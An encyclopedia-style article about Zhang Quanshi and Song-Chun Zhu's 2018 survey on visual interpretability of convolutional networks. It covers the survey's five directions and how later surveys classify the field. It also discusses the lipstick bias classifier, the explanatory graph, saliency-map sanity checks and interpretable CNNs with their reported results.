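# Zhang Quanshi and Song-Chun Zhu's 2018 survey "Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning"

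## The survey, its sorting of the field and its citation record

*Visual interpretability for deep learning*, by Zhang Quanshi and Song-Chun Zhu, reviews research into how image-recognition networks work internally. It appeared in January 2018 in *Frontiers of Information Technology & Electronic Engineering*, volume 19, issue 1, pages 27 to 39, and a preprint followed in February. The journal received the manuscript on 2 December 2017 and accepted the revision on 25 January. The US Office of Naval Research, the National Science Foundation and DARPA funded the work. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a programme on explainable AI.

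Zhang and Zhu were both at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) at the time. According to the biographical page *Quanshi Zhang*, Zhang received a doctorate from the University of Tokyo in 2014, then joined UCLA as a postdoctoral researcher, and now leads an interpretability laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. Zhu supervised Zhang's postdoctoral work and had already written about And-Or graphs, which appear repeatedly in the survey. These graphs are hierarchies in which AND nodes combine parts and OR nodes list alternatives.

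### What a CNN computes

The survey deals with convolutional neural networks, or CNNs. A CNN passes an image through a stack of layers, each with many small pattern detectors called filters. For example, a picture might be four pixels wide and four high, with black pixels (0) in the two left columns and white ones (1) in the two right columns. A simple filter could be the pair of weights −1 and +1. At each position along a row, the computer multiplies two neighbouring pixels by the two weights and adds the products. Every row is 0, 0, 1, 1, so the results are 0, 1, 0. The grid of all these results is the filter's feature map. It has a stripe of ones down the middle, where the filter has detected the vertical edge between black and white.

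The next layer applies its own filters to the feature maps of the layer below, so edges can combine into textures and, in higher layers, into something like a beak or an eye. Training sets the filters' weights by adjusting them over many labelled images until the network's final output mostly matches the labels.

Anyone with a copy of a CNN can read every weight and recompute every feature map, but people still call it a black box because it is hard to tell what those numbers mean. Its feature maps can contain tens of millions of units, and a single filter in a high layer may respond to both an animal's head and its tail. An output such as "bird, 0.9" doesn't show which parts of the picture affected the result, or why.

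Zhang and Zhu wanted to know what a network's middle layers represent, partly to judge whether the network could be trusted. A network can score well on test images and still rely on the wrong features. One, for example, judged whether a face wore lipstick partly from the eyes. They also hoped that understanding the middle layers would let people correct a network's mistakes at the level of concepts, train new networks from a few annotated images, and perhaps one day merge several CNNs into a single general one.

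### Five directions

Visualization produces pictures of what a filter responds to. Most methods use gradients. They calculate how much one unit's score would rise if each pixel changed slightly, adjust the image accordingly, and repeat until they have a synthetic picture that strongly activates the unit. Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox instead trained a second network to turn feature maps back into images. Zhang and Zhu are more cautious about those pictures, because there is no mathematical guarantee that they show exactly what the CNN has encoded. The survey also includes a method by Bolei Zhou and colleagues for measuring which patch of the image actually activates a unit. This patch is smaller than the size of the filters would suggest.

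Diagnosis is the loosest of the groups. Some researchers study how the features of different object categories are distributed inside a network, or how well features from one task work for another. Others compute which regions of an image contributed most to an output. This work includes two well-known explanation tools, Grad-CAM and LIME. Others search for the smallest change to an image that flips the prediction. To find blind spots, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues divided a network's feature space into thousands of small groups, showed sample images from each, and treated a group with mixed contents as a sign of a flaw. Zhang contributed a test for bias, which is the source of the lipstick example.

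Disentanglement means separating the patterns that one filter mixes, so that people can name or locate each one. The main example is Zhang's explanatory graph, in which every node stands for one object-part pattern. Zhang also fitted a decision tree to the fully connected layers, the last stage of a CNN. For a given image, the tree lists the filters behind the network's prediction and the share each contributed, but does not itself classify the image. It arranges the possible lines of reasoning from general to specific.

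A researcher can also train a network whose middle layers are interpretable from the start, instead of explaining a finished one. The survey's first example is Zhang's interpretable CNN, which adds a training loss that pushes each high-layer filter towards a single object part. Tianfu Wu and colleagues built an object detector that uses an And-Or graph to parse each object into parts while it draws the bounding box. In the capsule network of Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton, each unit outputs a vector instead of a single number. The vector's length gives the strength of the response, and its direction encodes properties of the detected object. After training on handwritten digits, individual entries of the vector controlled properties such as stroke thickness and width. InfoGAN, a network that generates images, divides its input into noise and a code, and its training rewards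 a code that carries information about the image. When trained on digits, it learned without labels to represent each digit's type, rotation and width in the code.

The last direction, middle-to-end learning, is training that starts from middle layers that are already understood and uses a little human guidance. Both examples in the survey are Zhang's work.

The categories in this list differ in two ways. Zhang and Zhu state outright that visualization, diagnosis and disentanglement all start from a trained CNN, while explainable models acquire their structure during training. They leave the second difference mostly implicit. Visualization and diagnosis show or test the patterns as they already exist in the network, whereas disentanglement and explainable models reorganize the patterns into units that a person can recognise. Middle-to-end learning then uses these reorganized units.

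Neither distinction holds everywhere. The survey puts the decision tree under disentanglement, with the methods for finished networks, but Zhang needed filters from the interpretable CNN's special training to attach object parts to the tree's reasons. It lists a paper by Zhiting Hu and colleagues under diagnosis, although they used rules of language to supervise the training of a second network, which looks much more like building than diagnosing. Zhang and Zhu themselves note that finding the image regions behind an output is similar to visualization. Apparently for that reason, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), with Zhang as first author, describes the survey as having four parts, with visualization and diagnosis combined into one.

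The order of the five is also a rough ranking by difficulty. Zhang and Zhu call visualization the most direct approach and a technical foundation for much of diagnosis, and they regard disentanglement and explainable models as harder. They offer no measure of difficulty, and their closest evidence is the remark that few studies had yet tried to train networks with clear middle layers. The ranking is still plausible. A researcher can compute a gradient for a unit without deciding what the unit means, but must decide how many patterns a filter contains to disentangle it, and the training labels do not give the answer. Building an explainable network also requires keeping it good at its task. Middle-to-end learning comes last because it depends on disentangled or explainable representations. Zhang and Zhu expected it to remain a fundamental research direction.

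In the preprint's introduction, Zhang and Zhu announce six directions but list only five. The journal version corrects the number, and the Chinese abstract also counts five topics. The missing sixth may have been evaluation metrics, which have their own section between explainable models and middle-to-end learning but are not in the list.

### What the survey covers

Zhang is the first author of seven of the survey's 47 references, and Zhu co-wrote three more, so about a fifth of the list is their own work. Fifteen of the sixteen figures also come from papers led by Zhang. This is partly because the subject was new. Twenty-one of the references date from 2017 or 2018, and some of Zhang's were still in press.

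The imbalance varies across the five directions. On visualization and diagnosis, the survey mostly covers other people's research. On disentanglement and middle-to-end learning, every method it describes is Zhang's, and the favourable performance comparisons also come from Zhang's papers. The survey is therefore a decent overview of the easier directions as they stood in 2017, but closer to a research programme for the harder ones.

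The survey deals almost entirely with images. Two of the papers it covers concern networks that answer questions about pictures, and Hu's method was used to classify the sentiment of texts. The survey does not discuss recurrent networks, which were then a standard tool for language.

### How later surveys sort the same field

Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, first divide methods by timing into post-hoc methods, which explain an existing model, and what they call ad-hoc methods, which build an interpretable one. They divide post-hoc methods into seven classes, including feature analysis, saliency (which parts of the input mattered) and proxies (simpler models that imitate the network). They describe the 2018 review as mainly about visual interpretability and reclassify its representative papers under these three classes. This is not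 quite fair, because all three classes are post-hoc, while capsule networks, InfoGAN and the interpretable CNN are ad-hoc by Fan and colleagues' own definition.

Fan and colleagues' claims about what earlier reviews lacked are better supported. One of their post-hoc classes covers advanced mathematical and physical analysis, which they consider essential and could not find in previous surveys. Zhang and Zhu have no such class, though Zhang later argued that explanation needs a mathematical theory. Fan and colleagues also fault another review for its limited scope, with only 49 references, while the 2018 survey has 47.

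In *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, Yu Zhang, Tiňo and colleagues (2021) sort methods along three axes instead of in a list. The first separates passive methods, which explain a trained network, from active ones, which change the network's design or training. The second is the type of explanation, ranked from most to least explanatory power as logic rules, the meaning of hidden units, attribution (assigning each part of an input a share of the output) and examples. The third is whether a method explains a single prediction (local), the whole network (global) or something in between. A heat map for one photograph, for example, is passive, attributive and local.

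A taxonomy can show gaps that a list does not. The overview table in *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability*, by Yu Zhang and colleagues, includes many passive attribution methods, but Zhang Quanshi's interpretable CNN is the only active method listed that gives meaning to hidden units. Yu Zhang's team describes the 2018 survey in one neutral sentence, as a review of work on middle-layer representations in computer vision. They complain more generally that most earlier surveys offer only "basic categorization or enumeration".

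*A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) is the recent survey closest in subject to Zhang and Zhu's. It classifies each method by intent (again passive or active), object (one image, a category or concept, or the whole model), form of explanation, and methodology. It borrows its methodology categories from the study of causation, separating methods that find associations, methods that intervene in the network, and methods that examine what would have happened with a different input. It classifies the interpretable CNN as active in intent and as an intervention in methodology, and lists an early part graph of Zhang's under structured representations.

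| Survey | Form of the sorting | Main divisions | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Zhu | One list | Visualization, diagnosis, disentanglement, explainable models, middle-to-end learning | CNNs for images |
| Fan and colleagues | A tree | Post-hoc (seven classes), ad-hoc (two classes) | Deep neural networks |
| Yu Zhang and colleagues | Three axes | Passive or active; type of explanation; local to global | Deep neural networks, rarely recurrent ones |
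| Wan and colleagues | Four sets of tags | Intent, object, presentation, methodology | Visual recognition |

All four surveys distinguish explaining a finished network from building an explainable one. That distinction can't be credited to the 2018 survey, because the term "post-hoc" was already in use. None of the later surveys gives middle-to-end learning its own class, though Zhang and Zhu expected the most from that direction. Explainable models have meanwhile become more numerous. Wan and colleagues cite concept bottleneck models, which first predict human-defined concepts and then derive the category from them, and a family of networks that compare image patches with learned prototypes.

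### Citations

By late May 2026, Crossref, a registry of permanent identifiers (DOIs) for scholarly works, had counted 730 works that cite the survey, or almost 90 a year since publication. Crossref relies on reference lists deposited by publishers and must match each citation to the journal article's DOI, so it can miss citations of the preprint and citations in theses or papers whose publishers deposit nothing. Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar extract references from the documents themselves, including preprints, and usually report higher totals.

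Citation counts can vary greatly depending on the counting rule. Rankless' *Quanshi Zhang*, a profile that uses the open research catalogue OpenAlex, lists about 4,400 citations for all of Zhang's work, but only 1,800 if the citing paper must itself be in the index and have citations of its own.

A citation count does not measure how later papers used the survey. Fan et al. and Yu Zhang et al. cite it as a predecessor, then sort the field their own way. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas (2023), in *FICNN*, engage with it more closely. They treat it as an early taxonomy, restate it as four directions, and then propose six factors of their own, such as how much annotation a method requires and whether its output corresponds to a concept people would recognise.

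Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas object mainly that existing surveys of this type conflate interpretation with explanation. They use "interpretation" for establishing what a model has learned from its training data as a whole, and "explanation" for justifying one prediction for one input. The objection applies to the survey's diagnosis group, which puts Grad-CAM, a method that accounts for a single output, together with the search for blind spots across a network's entire feature space. But the distinction is not settled, and Yu Zhang and colleagues and Wan and colleagues both treat the two words as interchangeable. Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas also find that earlier surveys consider too few methods, which seems a fair criticism of this one, since it lists only 47 references.

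None of these three citing works adopts the five directions as a working scheme. They are a small sample of the 730, however, and anyone writing a new survey has a reason to find fault with older ones. Wan and colleagues do not cite the survey among their 200 references, although they cite at least seven papers that Zhang wrote or co-wrote. These include the conference and journal versions of the interpretable CNN paper, but not the paper on the explanatory graph, to which the 2018 survey devotes more figures than to any other work.

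## Explaining a trained network: the lipstick classifier and the explanatory graph

### Pictures of what a unit detects

The edge filter with weights −1 and +1 illustrates gradient visualization. Its score for two neighbouring pixels is the brightness of the right pixel minus that of the left. The gradient lists how fast the score rises as each pixel gets brighter, so it is −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right. A program can start from plain grey and repeatedly add a small multiple of the gradient. The left pixel darkens and the right one brightens until they are black and white, the pattern that gives this filter its highest score. For a unit in a higher layer, the program combines the gradients of all the layers between the image and the unit (backpropagation). It recalculates them after every step because they now change with the image.

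The finished picture excites the unit, since the program has measured the unit's score on it. Other pictures may excite it too, but the climb ends at one local peak of the score. As Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2017) note in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge via an Explanatory Graph*, a filter that responds to several patterns therefore yields either a picture of only one of them or a chaotic picture.

The up-convolutional net of Dosovitskiy and Brox works in the opposite direction to a CNN, enlarging the feature maps that the CNN produced for an image step by step into a full-size picture. It is trained to make that picture resemble the original image. It can then turn any feature map, including one that a researcher has edited, into a picture. However, feature maps lose detail, and the up-convolutional net fills the gaps with whatever was typical of its own training images. A crisp feather in the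 picture may therefore come from this net and not from the CNN. This is presumably why Zhang and Zhu attach a warning to such pictures.

Despite the survey's warning, Zhang and colleagues used an up-convolutional net to illustrate the explanatory graph. They set to zero every response that the graph's strongest nodes did not account for, then passed the rest through the net. They took the resulting pictures of animals as a sign that the graph captures the animal and ignores the background, but the warning applies to these pictures as well.

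### The lipstick classifier

The last of the survey's five kinds of diagnosis is the discovery of biased representations, and its only example is the lipstick classifier.

In *Examining CNN Representations with respect to Dataset Bias*, Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2017) trained AlexNet, an early and fairly small CNN, on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, such as smiling, black hair and wearing lipstick. When they covered the mouth in a photograph or pasted another mouth over it, the lipstick score did not change significantly. The survey's figure shows original, masked and pasted versions, with scores from +12.17 to +19.77. Any score above zero counts as lipstick. Although the scores vary by more than seven points, even +12.17 means a probability above 99.99% under the logistic loss that the paper describes for yes-or-no attributes.

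A couple of edited faces are weak evidence about a whole network, and someone has to suspect a problem involving the mouth before thinking to cover it. The paper's main contribution is a way to search all the attributes for such flaws without any test images.

For a single photograph, an attribute's score is close to a weighted sum of the activations in one layer, and backpropagation supplies the weights. Zhang and colleagues keep only a small set of activations that still reproduces the score well across the training photographs. This leaves a list of weights, **v**, that shows where the evidence for the attribute lies. They compare the lists for two attributes by the cosine of the angle between them:

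cos(**v**₁, **v**₂) = (**v**₁ · **v**₂) / (|**v**₁| |**v**₂|)

The cosine is 1 if the network uses the same evidence for both attributes, −1 if it uses the same evidence in opposite ways, and 0 if the two attributes share no evidence. Suppose there were only three activations, for hair, eyes and mouth. A sound network might have the weights (1, 0, 0) for black hair and (0, 0, 1) for smiling, with a cosine of 0. If biased photographs had led the network to use the eyes for both attributes, the weights might be (1, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1), with a cosine of 0.5.

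Next, people state which attributes should go together. Lipstick, for example, should go with heavy makeup but have nothing to do with black hair. The researchers labelled 597 pairs of face attributes, 549 of them as unrelated. The labels don't specify a cosine for each pair, so the researchers used the mean and spread of the network's own cosines among all pairs with the same label as the norm. For each pair, they then used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far its cosines across the training photographs departed from that norm. This divergence is zero for two identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

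This procedure assumes that the network has learned most pairs correctly. If the same flaw affected most of the unrelated pairs, it would shift the norm and the method would miss it.

The network can conflict with the human labels in two ways. If people expect a link between two attributes and the network has almost none, the pair is a blind spot. For instance, the face network had not learned the expected link between earrings and "attractive". If the network strongly links two attributes that people consider unrelated, it will probably make mistakes on photographs that have one attribute without the other. Zhang and colleagues call such a pair a failure mode, and they tested the idea on new photographs. For the five worst failure modes, accuracy averaged 74% on ordinary photographs but 40%, below chance, on photographs with the suspect combinations. A simpler search, based only on how often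 labels occurred together in the training data, found combinations on which accuracy was 60%. On a second dataset, of outdoor and indoor scenes, the new method's advantage was much smaller.

Ordinary testing would not have revealed the lipstick problem. The network's error rate for lipstick was 8.1%, below the 11.1% average, yet lipstick was among the four attributes with the most biased representations. Test photographs of celebrities probably contain the same coincidental links between makeup and appearance as the training photographs, so a network that relies on those links still scores well.

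It is less clear that the network was wrong. Zhang and colleagues concede that a network may recognise lipstick from rosy cheeks, an indirect but real cue. A conflict shows that the network's evidence differs from what people would accept, and those people have to decide whether the difference matters.

It does seem to matter when the eyes are hidden. In *Directing DNNs Attention for Facial Attribution Classification* (2019), another AlexNet detected lipstick with about 92.9% accuracy on ordinary test faces but only 83.5% on faces with sunglasses, which leave the mouth visible. Further training that directed the network to the mouth raised accuracy on the faces with sunglasses to 86.6%, recovering only a third of the loss. Either the training did not fully redirect the network or the sunglasses lowered accuracy in some other way.

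### How far to trust a heat map

The lipstick paper illustrates its findings with heat maps, and much of the other work the survey groups under diagnosis consists of ways to produce them. A heat map, or saliency map, colours each part of an image according to how much it affected the output. Nine months after the survey appeared, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the trained network at all.

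In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change substantially. In the other, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the feature maps of the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back to the image, failed. Its maps hardly changed when they randomized the weights, and looked much like the output of an edge detector, which needs no training. Some other methods gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, which add up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one, the outline of a bird was still visible after they randomized several layers,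 although the signs of the values no longer matched.

These results weaken the survey's case for gradients, since using gradients evidently does not guarantee a faithful picture. Zhang and Zhu considered the mainstream gradient methods mathematically safer than up-convolutional nets, and they list the paper that introduced guided backpropagation among those methods.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) treats passing the tests as necessary but not sufficient. Failures can also be ambiguous, because similarity scores can stay high when some of the image's structure survives the randomization. Binder and colleagues showed this in 2023, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out one common similarity score for that reason.

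Saliency maps are still among the most widely used tools for interpreting image classifiers, according to *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), but researchers have no agreed way of ranking them. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen compared several methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans. They removed patches of each scan in the map's order of importance and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. When they painted the patches black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347 and a random order 0.355, where lower is better, so the map seemed barely better than a random order. When they instead excluded the patches from the network's internal calculations, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. They consider the second procedure more reliable, because black patches make a scan unlike any the network was trained on.

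Their network was a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and calculates how much each patch should use information from the others. Transformers have replaced CNNs in much of computer vision, and the older evidence about heat maps doesn't carry over well. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, tested 13 methods on eight networks and found that rankings from CNNs were unreliable for transformers. Even on CNNs, Grad-CAM's high scores for locating objects came largely from a lenient metric. Anyone who relies on a heat map today needs to test it on the network they are using, preferably in more than one way. The lipstick finding is less vulnerable to this problem than most because covering the mouth tests the network directly, without a map.

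### The explanatory graph

A single high-layer filter may fire for both the head and the tail of a horse. Its feature map for a photograph then has a peak at each, and perhaps a third in the background. The explanatory graph separates these peaks without part labels. It assumes that an animal's parts keep fairly steady positions relative to one another across pictures, while noise does not.

Zhang and colleagues first trained the network further on a single category, such as horses, and then built the graph in these steps:

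1. They chose how many patterns to look for in each filter. For VGG-16, a CNN with thirteen convolutional layers, they used four of those layers and gave each filter 40 nodes in the lower two and 20 in the upper two.
2. The program started with the highest layer and placed each filter's nodes where its activations tended to cluster.
3. In the next layer down, it connected each node to 15 nodes in the layer above. An edge records that two patterns occur together and how far apart they usually are. If a tail node normally lies 40 pixels to the left of a hindquarters node, and the hindquarters are at pixel 100 in a new photograph, the program expects the tail near pixel 60.
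4. It credited each activation to the nodes that best predicted its position, with a dummy node for noise. It then adjusted the nodes' positions and edges to fit, and repeated this for 20 rounds before moving down a layer.

For a new photograph, the finished graph shows which parts are present and where they are. Zhang and Zhu also want it to show how many patterns each filter has memorized, but it can't really do so because the researchers set the number of nodes in advance.

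To test whether the nodes are useful, Zhang and colleagues used them to find animals' heads in new pictures. They drew a box around the head in only three pictures per category. An And-Or graph represented the three heads as alternatives and linked each to suitable nodes of the explanatory graph. The competing methods received the same three boxes. The table shows the average error, a normalized distance between the predicted and true positions.

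| Pictures | Explanatory graph | Next-best method in the main comparison | Zhang's earlier method with part labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILSVRC animals | 0.125 | 0.184 | 0.134 |
| Pascal VOC animals | 0.177 | 0.244 | 0.177 |
| CUB birds | 0.086 | 0.233 | 0.092 |

According to the survey, the graph reduced the error by about a third compared with the next-best method. The reduction was 32% for the ILSVRC animals, 27% for Pascal VOC and 63% for birds. For ILSVRC and Pascal VOC, the next-best method was a simple classifier that Zhang and colleagues had designed for the comparison. The best method by other researchers had errors of 0.225 and 0.260, respectively. The survey's figure leaves out the method in the last column, an earlier one by Zhang that the explanatory graph barely beat. That method also used an And-Or graph, but selected its patterns with the help of part labels. Much of the lead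 over the other methods may therefore come from the And-Or graph and not from splitting the filters. Still, patterns found without part labels worked as well as patterns chosen with them, which is a respectable result.

The test shows that the nodes detect parts such as heads well, but not that the network relies on those parts to recognise a horse. Zhang and colleagues call the graph a rough representation of the CNN. A follow-up paper, *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (2018), adds that textures remain difficult to separate. This is unsurprising because the method relies on relative positions, and a texture such as fur can appear almost anywhere on an animal.

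Researchers now call units that mix patterns polysemantic. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) attributes the mixing to networks representing more concepts than they have neurons, which spreads each concept over several neurons. The main remedy is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a much longer list of features, only a few of which are active at once. For CNNs, *Spectral Superposition* (2026) also cites work by Hesse and colleagues that splits mixed channels into separate components of the network. Neither method has solved the problem, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes as "a pervasive challenge".

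### The decision tree

The explanatory graph covers the convolutional layers but not the fully connected layers that turn their features into a prediction. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNNs via Decision Trees*, dealt with that last stage. For any one image, the fully connected layers act like a weighted sum, so the score *y* for a category such as "bird" is approximately

*y* ≈ *g*₁*x*₁ + *g*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*

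Here *x*₁ is the strength of the first filter's response, *g*₁ is that filter's weight, which comes from the gradient, and *b* is a constant. Each product of a response and its weight is one filter's contribution to the score. For example, a head filter with a response of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the score.

The weights differ between images because a flying bird and a standing bird activate different units. To find common cases, the program starts with a separate branch for each training image of the category and repeatedly merges branches with similar weights. Nodes near the root then represent reasons shared by many images, while each leaf represents a single image.

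In the survey's example, a head filter contributes 23.2% of a prediction and a feet filter 7.2%. The decision-tree paper gives 2.32% and 0.72% for what is evidently the same example. The smaller figures are more plausible because the top layer of such a network has hundreds of filters.

A filter's percentage also doesn't measure how much the score would fall without it, because removing the head from the picture would switch other units on or off and so change the weights of the remaining filters. The percentages are informative only if each filter has a clear meaning. In an ordinary CNN, a filter with a 2.32% share might respond to both heads and tails, so Zhang and colleagues first trained the network using the interpretable CNN's method.

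## Building an explainable network: filters trained to detect object parts

The decision tree needed filters that each had one clear meaning. *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and Zhu, 2017) had already presented a way to train them. The method adds a mask and an extra loss to the top of an ordinary CNN, both of which depend on a set of templates. The mask is applied to every image, while the loss is used only during training.

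### Templates and the mask

Suppose a filter's feature map is a grid of 8 by 8 numbers. The interpretable CNN then has 64 positive templates, one for each cell where an object part might appear. Each template is itself an 8 by 8 grid that describes the ideal feature map for a part in that cell. Leaving out a scaling constant, the template's value at a distance of *d* steps from the chosen cell, counted horizontally and vertically, is

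max(1 − 4*d*/*n*, −1)

where *n* is the width of the grid. The values are 1 at the cell itself, 0.5 one step away, 0 at two steps, −0.5 at three, and −1 from there on. A 65th template, for images without the part, is −1 everywhere.

To measure how well a feature map fits a template, the program multiplies the two cell by cell and adds the products. A map with a single response of 4, at a cat's head, scores 4 on the template for that cell. If the filter also has a response of 3 at a leg five steps away, the score falls to 1, because the template is −1 there.

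The mask uses the same templates. For each image, the program finds where the filter responds most strongly, multiplies the map by the template centred on that position, and sets any negative results to zero. This removes the response to the leg and passes the response to the head to the next layer.

### The loss

The mask only hides stray responses, whereas the loss trains the filter to stop producing them. It is the negative of the mutual information between the feature maps *X* and the templates *T*:

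Loss = −MI(*X*; *T*) = −Σ*ₜ* p(*t*) Σ*ₓ* p(*x*|*t*) log [p(*x*|*t*) / p(*x*)]

Mutual information here measures how much can be learned from a feature map about which template applies, and lowering the loss raises it. The probability p(*x*|*t*) grows exponentially with the score for how well feature map *x* fits template *t*. Zhang and colleagues' settings make all 65 templates equally likely in advance.

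Apart from a constant, the loss consists of two kinds of uncertainty. One is uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category. To reduce it, the filter has to respond strongly to its own category and weakly to all others. In one VGG-16 network from *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, the average peak response was 949 on a filter's own category and 82 on the rest. Without the loss, the averages were 41 and 13.

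The other uncertainty is about the part's location. It is one bit when a map fits two places equally well and zero when the map fits only one. Reducing this uncertainty pushes the filter to respond at a single place in each image.

Training needs only the category labels that an ordinary classifier uses, not part labels. The program takes the cell with the strongest response as the location of the part, whatever the part may be, and assigns the filter to the category whose images activate it most. A filter that starts out slightly more responsive to heads than to legs will therefore tend to become a head filter.

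The drawback is that nobody chooses which parts the filters learn to detect. A filter may detect a region that has no name, such as the head and neck together, and many filters may detect the same part. When the researchers labelled the filters of a network trained on cat images by hand, 56% detected eyes and 33% detected the nose or mouth.

### When repetition is not texture

The method assumes that a filter that fires in many places is detecting a simple pattern, such as a texture, colour or edge. Zhang and colleagues argue that even the left and right eyes can have separate filters, because their surroundings are mirrored rather than identical.

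The assumption fails for parts that repeat in similar surroundings, such as the windows of an office block or the legs of a centipede. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) describes a case in an ordinary AlexNet. People had labelled one unit a window detector, but the automatic scoring matched it to the texture "chequered". The interpretable CNN's loss would push such a filter towards a single window. It would also push a good head filter towards a single head if the picture contained two cats. The method's developers concede that it assumes one object per image.

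The method also assumes that categories do not share parts, so a dog's eye and a cat's eye need different filters. The number of filters needed therefore grows with the number of categories. The top convolutional layer of VGG-16 has 512 filters, fewer than one for each of the 1,000 categories in the ImageNet competition.

Textures such as a zebra's stripes can also be useful evidence, but the interpretable CNN is poorly suited to them. Zhang and colleagues found that it could be fooled by slightly smaller image changes than an ordinary CNN, and they attribute this to its neglect of textures. A successor, introduced in *Interpretable Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), sorts filters into groups and trains the filters in each group to respond to the same part or region, including shapeless regions such as the sky.

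### Two measures of interpretability

Zhang and Zhu describe two ways to check whether a filter has a clear meaning. The first is Network Dissection. Bau and colleagues collected images labelled for 1,197 concepts, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each filter, they keep the strongest 0.5% of its responses and enlarge the feature map to image size, which gives the filter's active region. The filter's score for a concept is the area this region shares with the labelled concept, divided by the total area the two cover. If the active region has 100 pixels, a labelled head has 150, and they share 50, the score is 50/200, or 0.25.

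Bau and colleagues count a filter as a detector of a concept if the score is above 0.04. This is lenient, since two regions of equal size pass if they share 8% of their area. Zhang and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.2 for object parts, which requires regions of equal size to share a third of their area. Bau's team also calculates one score over the whole collection of images, while the survey describes scoring each image and then calculating the proportion that pass.

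*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) supports dividing by the total area. In its example, a neuron fires only on cats and dogs. Only the concept "pet" gets a perfect overlap score, whereas precision and recall, two common alternatives, do not single out the right concept. However, any such score depends on the labels, so a filter gets a low score if it detects something outside the 1,197 concepts, even something a person would recognise at once.

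Bau and colleagues also showed that an accurate network is not necessarily interpretable. They used a random rotation to replace each of the 256 filters in one layer with a mixture of all 256. A later layer can undo the rotation exactly, so the network can still give the same answers, but the number of concepts that had their own detector fell by 80%. In a 2020 update, Bau and colleagues studied the causal role of individual units.

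The second measure, location instability, comes from Zhang's paper on the explanatory graph. It needs only a few labelled landmarks, such as the centre of the head. For each image, the program measures the distance from the filter's strongest response to the landmark and divides it by the image's diagonal. The instability is the standard deviation of this distance across images, averaged over landmarks and filters.

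Suppose four bird photographs each have a diagonal of 100 pixels. One filter's strongest response is 10, 10, 14 and 14 pixels from the centre of the head. Dividing by the diagonal gives distances of 0.10, 0.10, 0.14 and 0.14, with a mean of 0.12 and a standard deviation of 0.02. A second filter responds most strongly near the head in two photographs and at the tail in the other two, 10, 10, 50 and 50 pixels from the centre of the head. Its mean is 0.30 and its standard deviation is 0.20, so it is less stable than the first filter, with ten times the standard deviation.

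This measure works for parts that have no names, but it uses only a filter's strongest response. A filter that always fires at both the head and the tail, but slightly more strongly at the head, would score as perfectly stable. The measure also fails for animals that bend a lot. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a snake, whose head and tail are not a fixed distance apart.

A bigger problem is that the interpretable CNN's loss trains each filter to have one clear peak. This in itself improves the location instability score, because the filter has no other peaks to switch between, so it should account for part of any improvement over an ordinary CNN. The test is still partly independent of the loss, which doesn't directly require the peak to fall on the same part in every image.

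### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues modified AlexNet and three VGG networks and tested them on 37 animal categories from the same three datasets used for the explanatory graph. The table gives the results for VGG-16. In the single-category tests, the network only had to distinguish images of one kind of animal from other images.

| Test | Ordinary VGG-16 | Interpretable VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
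| Location instability, ILSVRC animals | 0.144 | 0.085 |
| Location instability, Pascal VOC animals | 0.139 | 0.096 |
| Location instability, CUB birds | 0.137 | 0.076 |
| Single-category accuracy, ILSVRC animals | 98.58% | 96.67% |
| Single-category accuracy, Pascal VOC animals | 98.66% | 95.39% |
| Single-category accuracy, CUB birds | 98.91% | 96.51% |
| Accuracy on six Pascal VOC animals at once | 89.71% | 91.60% |

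On Pascal VOC, the average filter's overlap score also rose, from 0.495 to 0.770 for VGG-16 but only from 0.257 to 0.390 for VGG-S.

On the Pascal VOC animals, the interpretable network's accuracy was only 3.3 percentage points lower than the ordinary network's, but its error rate was more than three times as high, at 4.6% compared with 1.3%. With several categories, the interpretable networks were more accurate than the ordinary ones, by as much as eight percentage points for VGG-S. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make the rest of the learning easier. But the interpretable networks also had an extra convolutional layer, which may explain some of the gain.

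The extra layer explains some of the improvement in location instability. The longer paper, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification*, reports that adding an extra layer to an ordinary VGG-16 lowered its instability on birds from 0.137 to 0.097, about two thirds of the way to the interpretable network's 0.076.

In another comparison, they kept the mask and left out the loss. In the top layer of VGG-16, instability on the Pascal VOC animals was 0.094 without the loss and 0.096 with it, and the other three networks also showed almost no difference. But one layer further down, the loss reduced instability from 0.134 to 0.126. It also raised the share of a filter's response that fell inside the mask from 37% to 57%. Over 40% of the response still came from outside the supposed part, so the claim that each filter represents one part is truer of the masked feature maps than of the filters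 themselves.

The researchers left out residual networks, whose shortcut connections mix the patterns of different filters in one feature map. This limits the method considerably, because these connections are now standard in CNNs and transformers.

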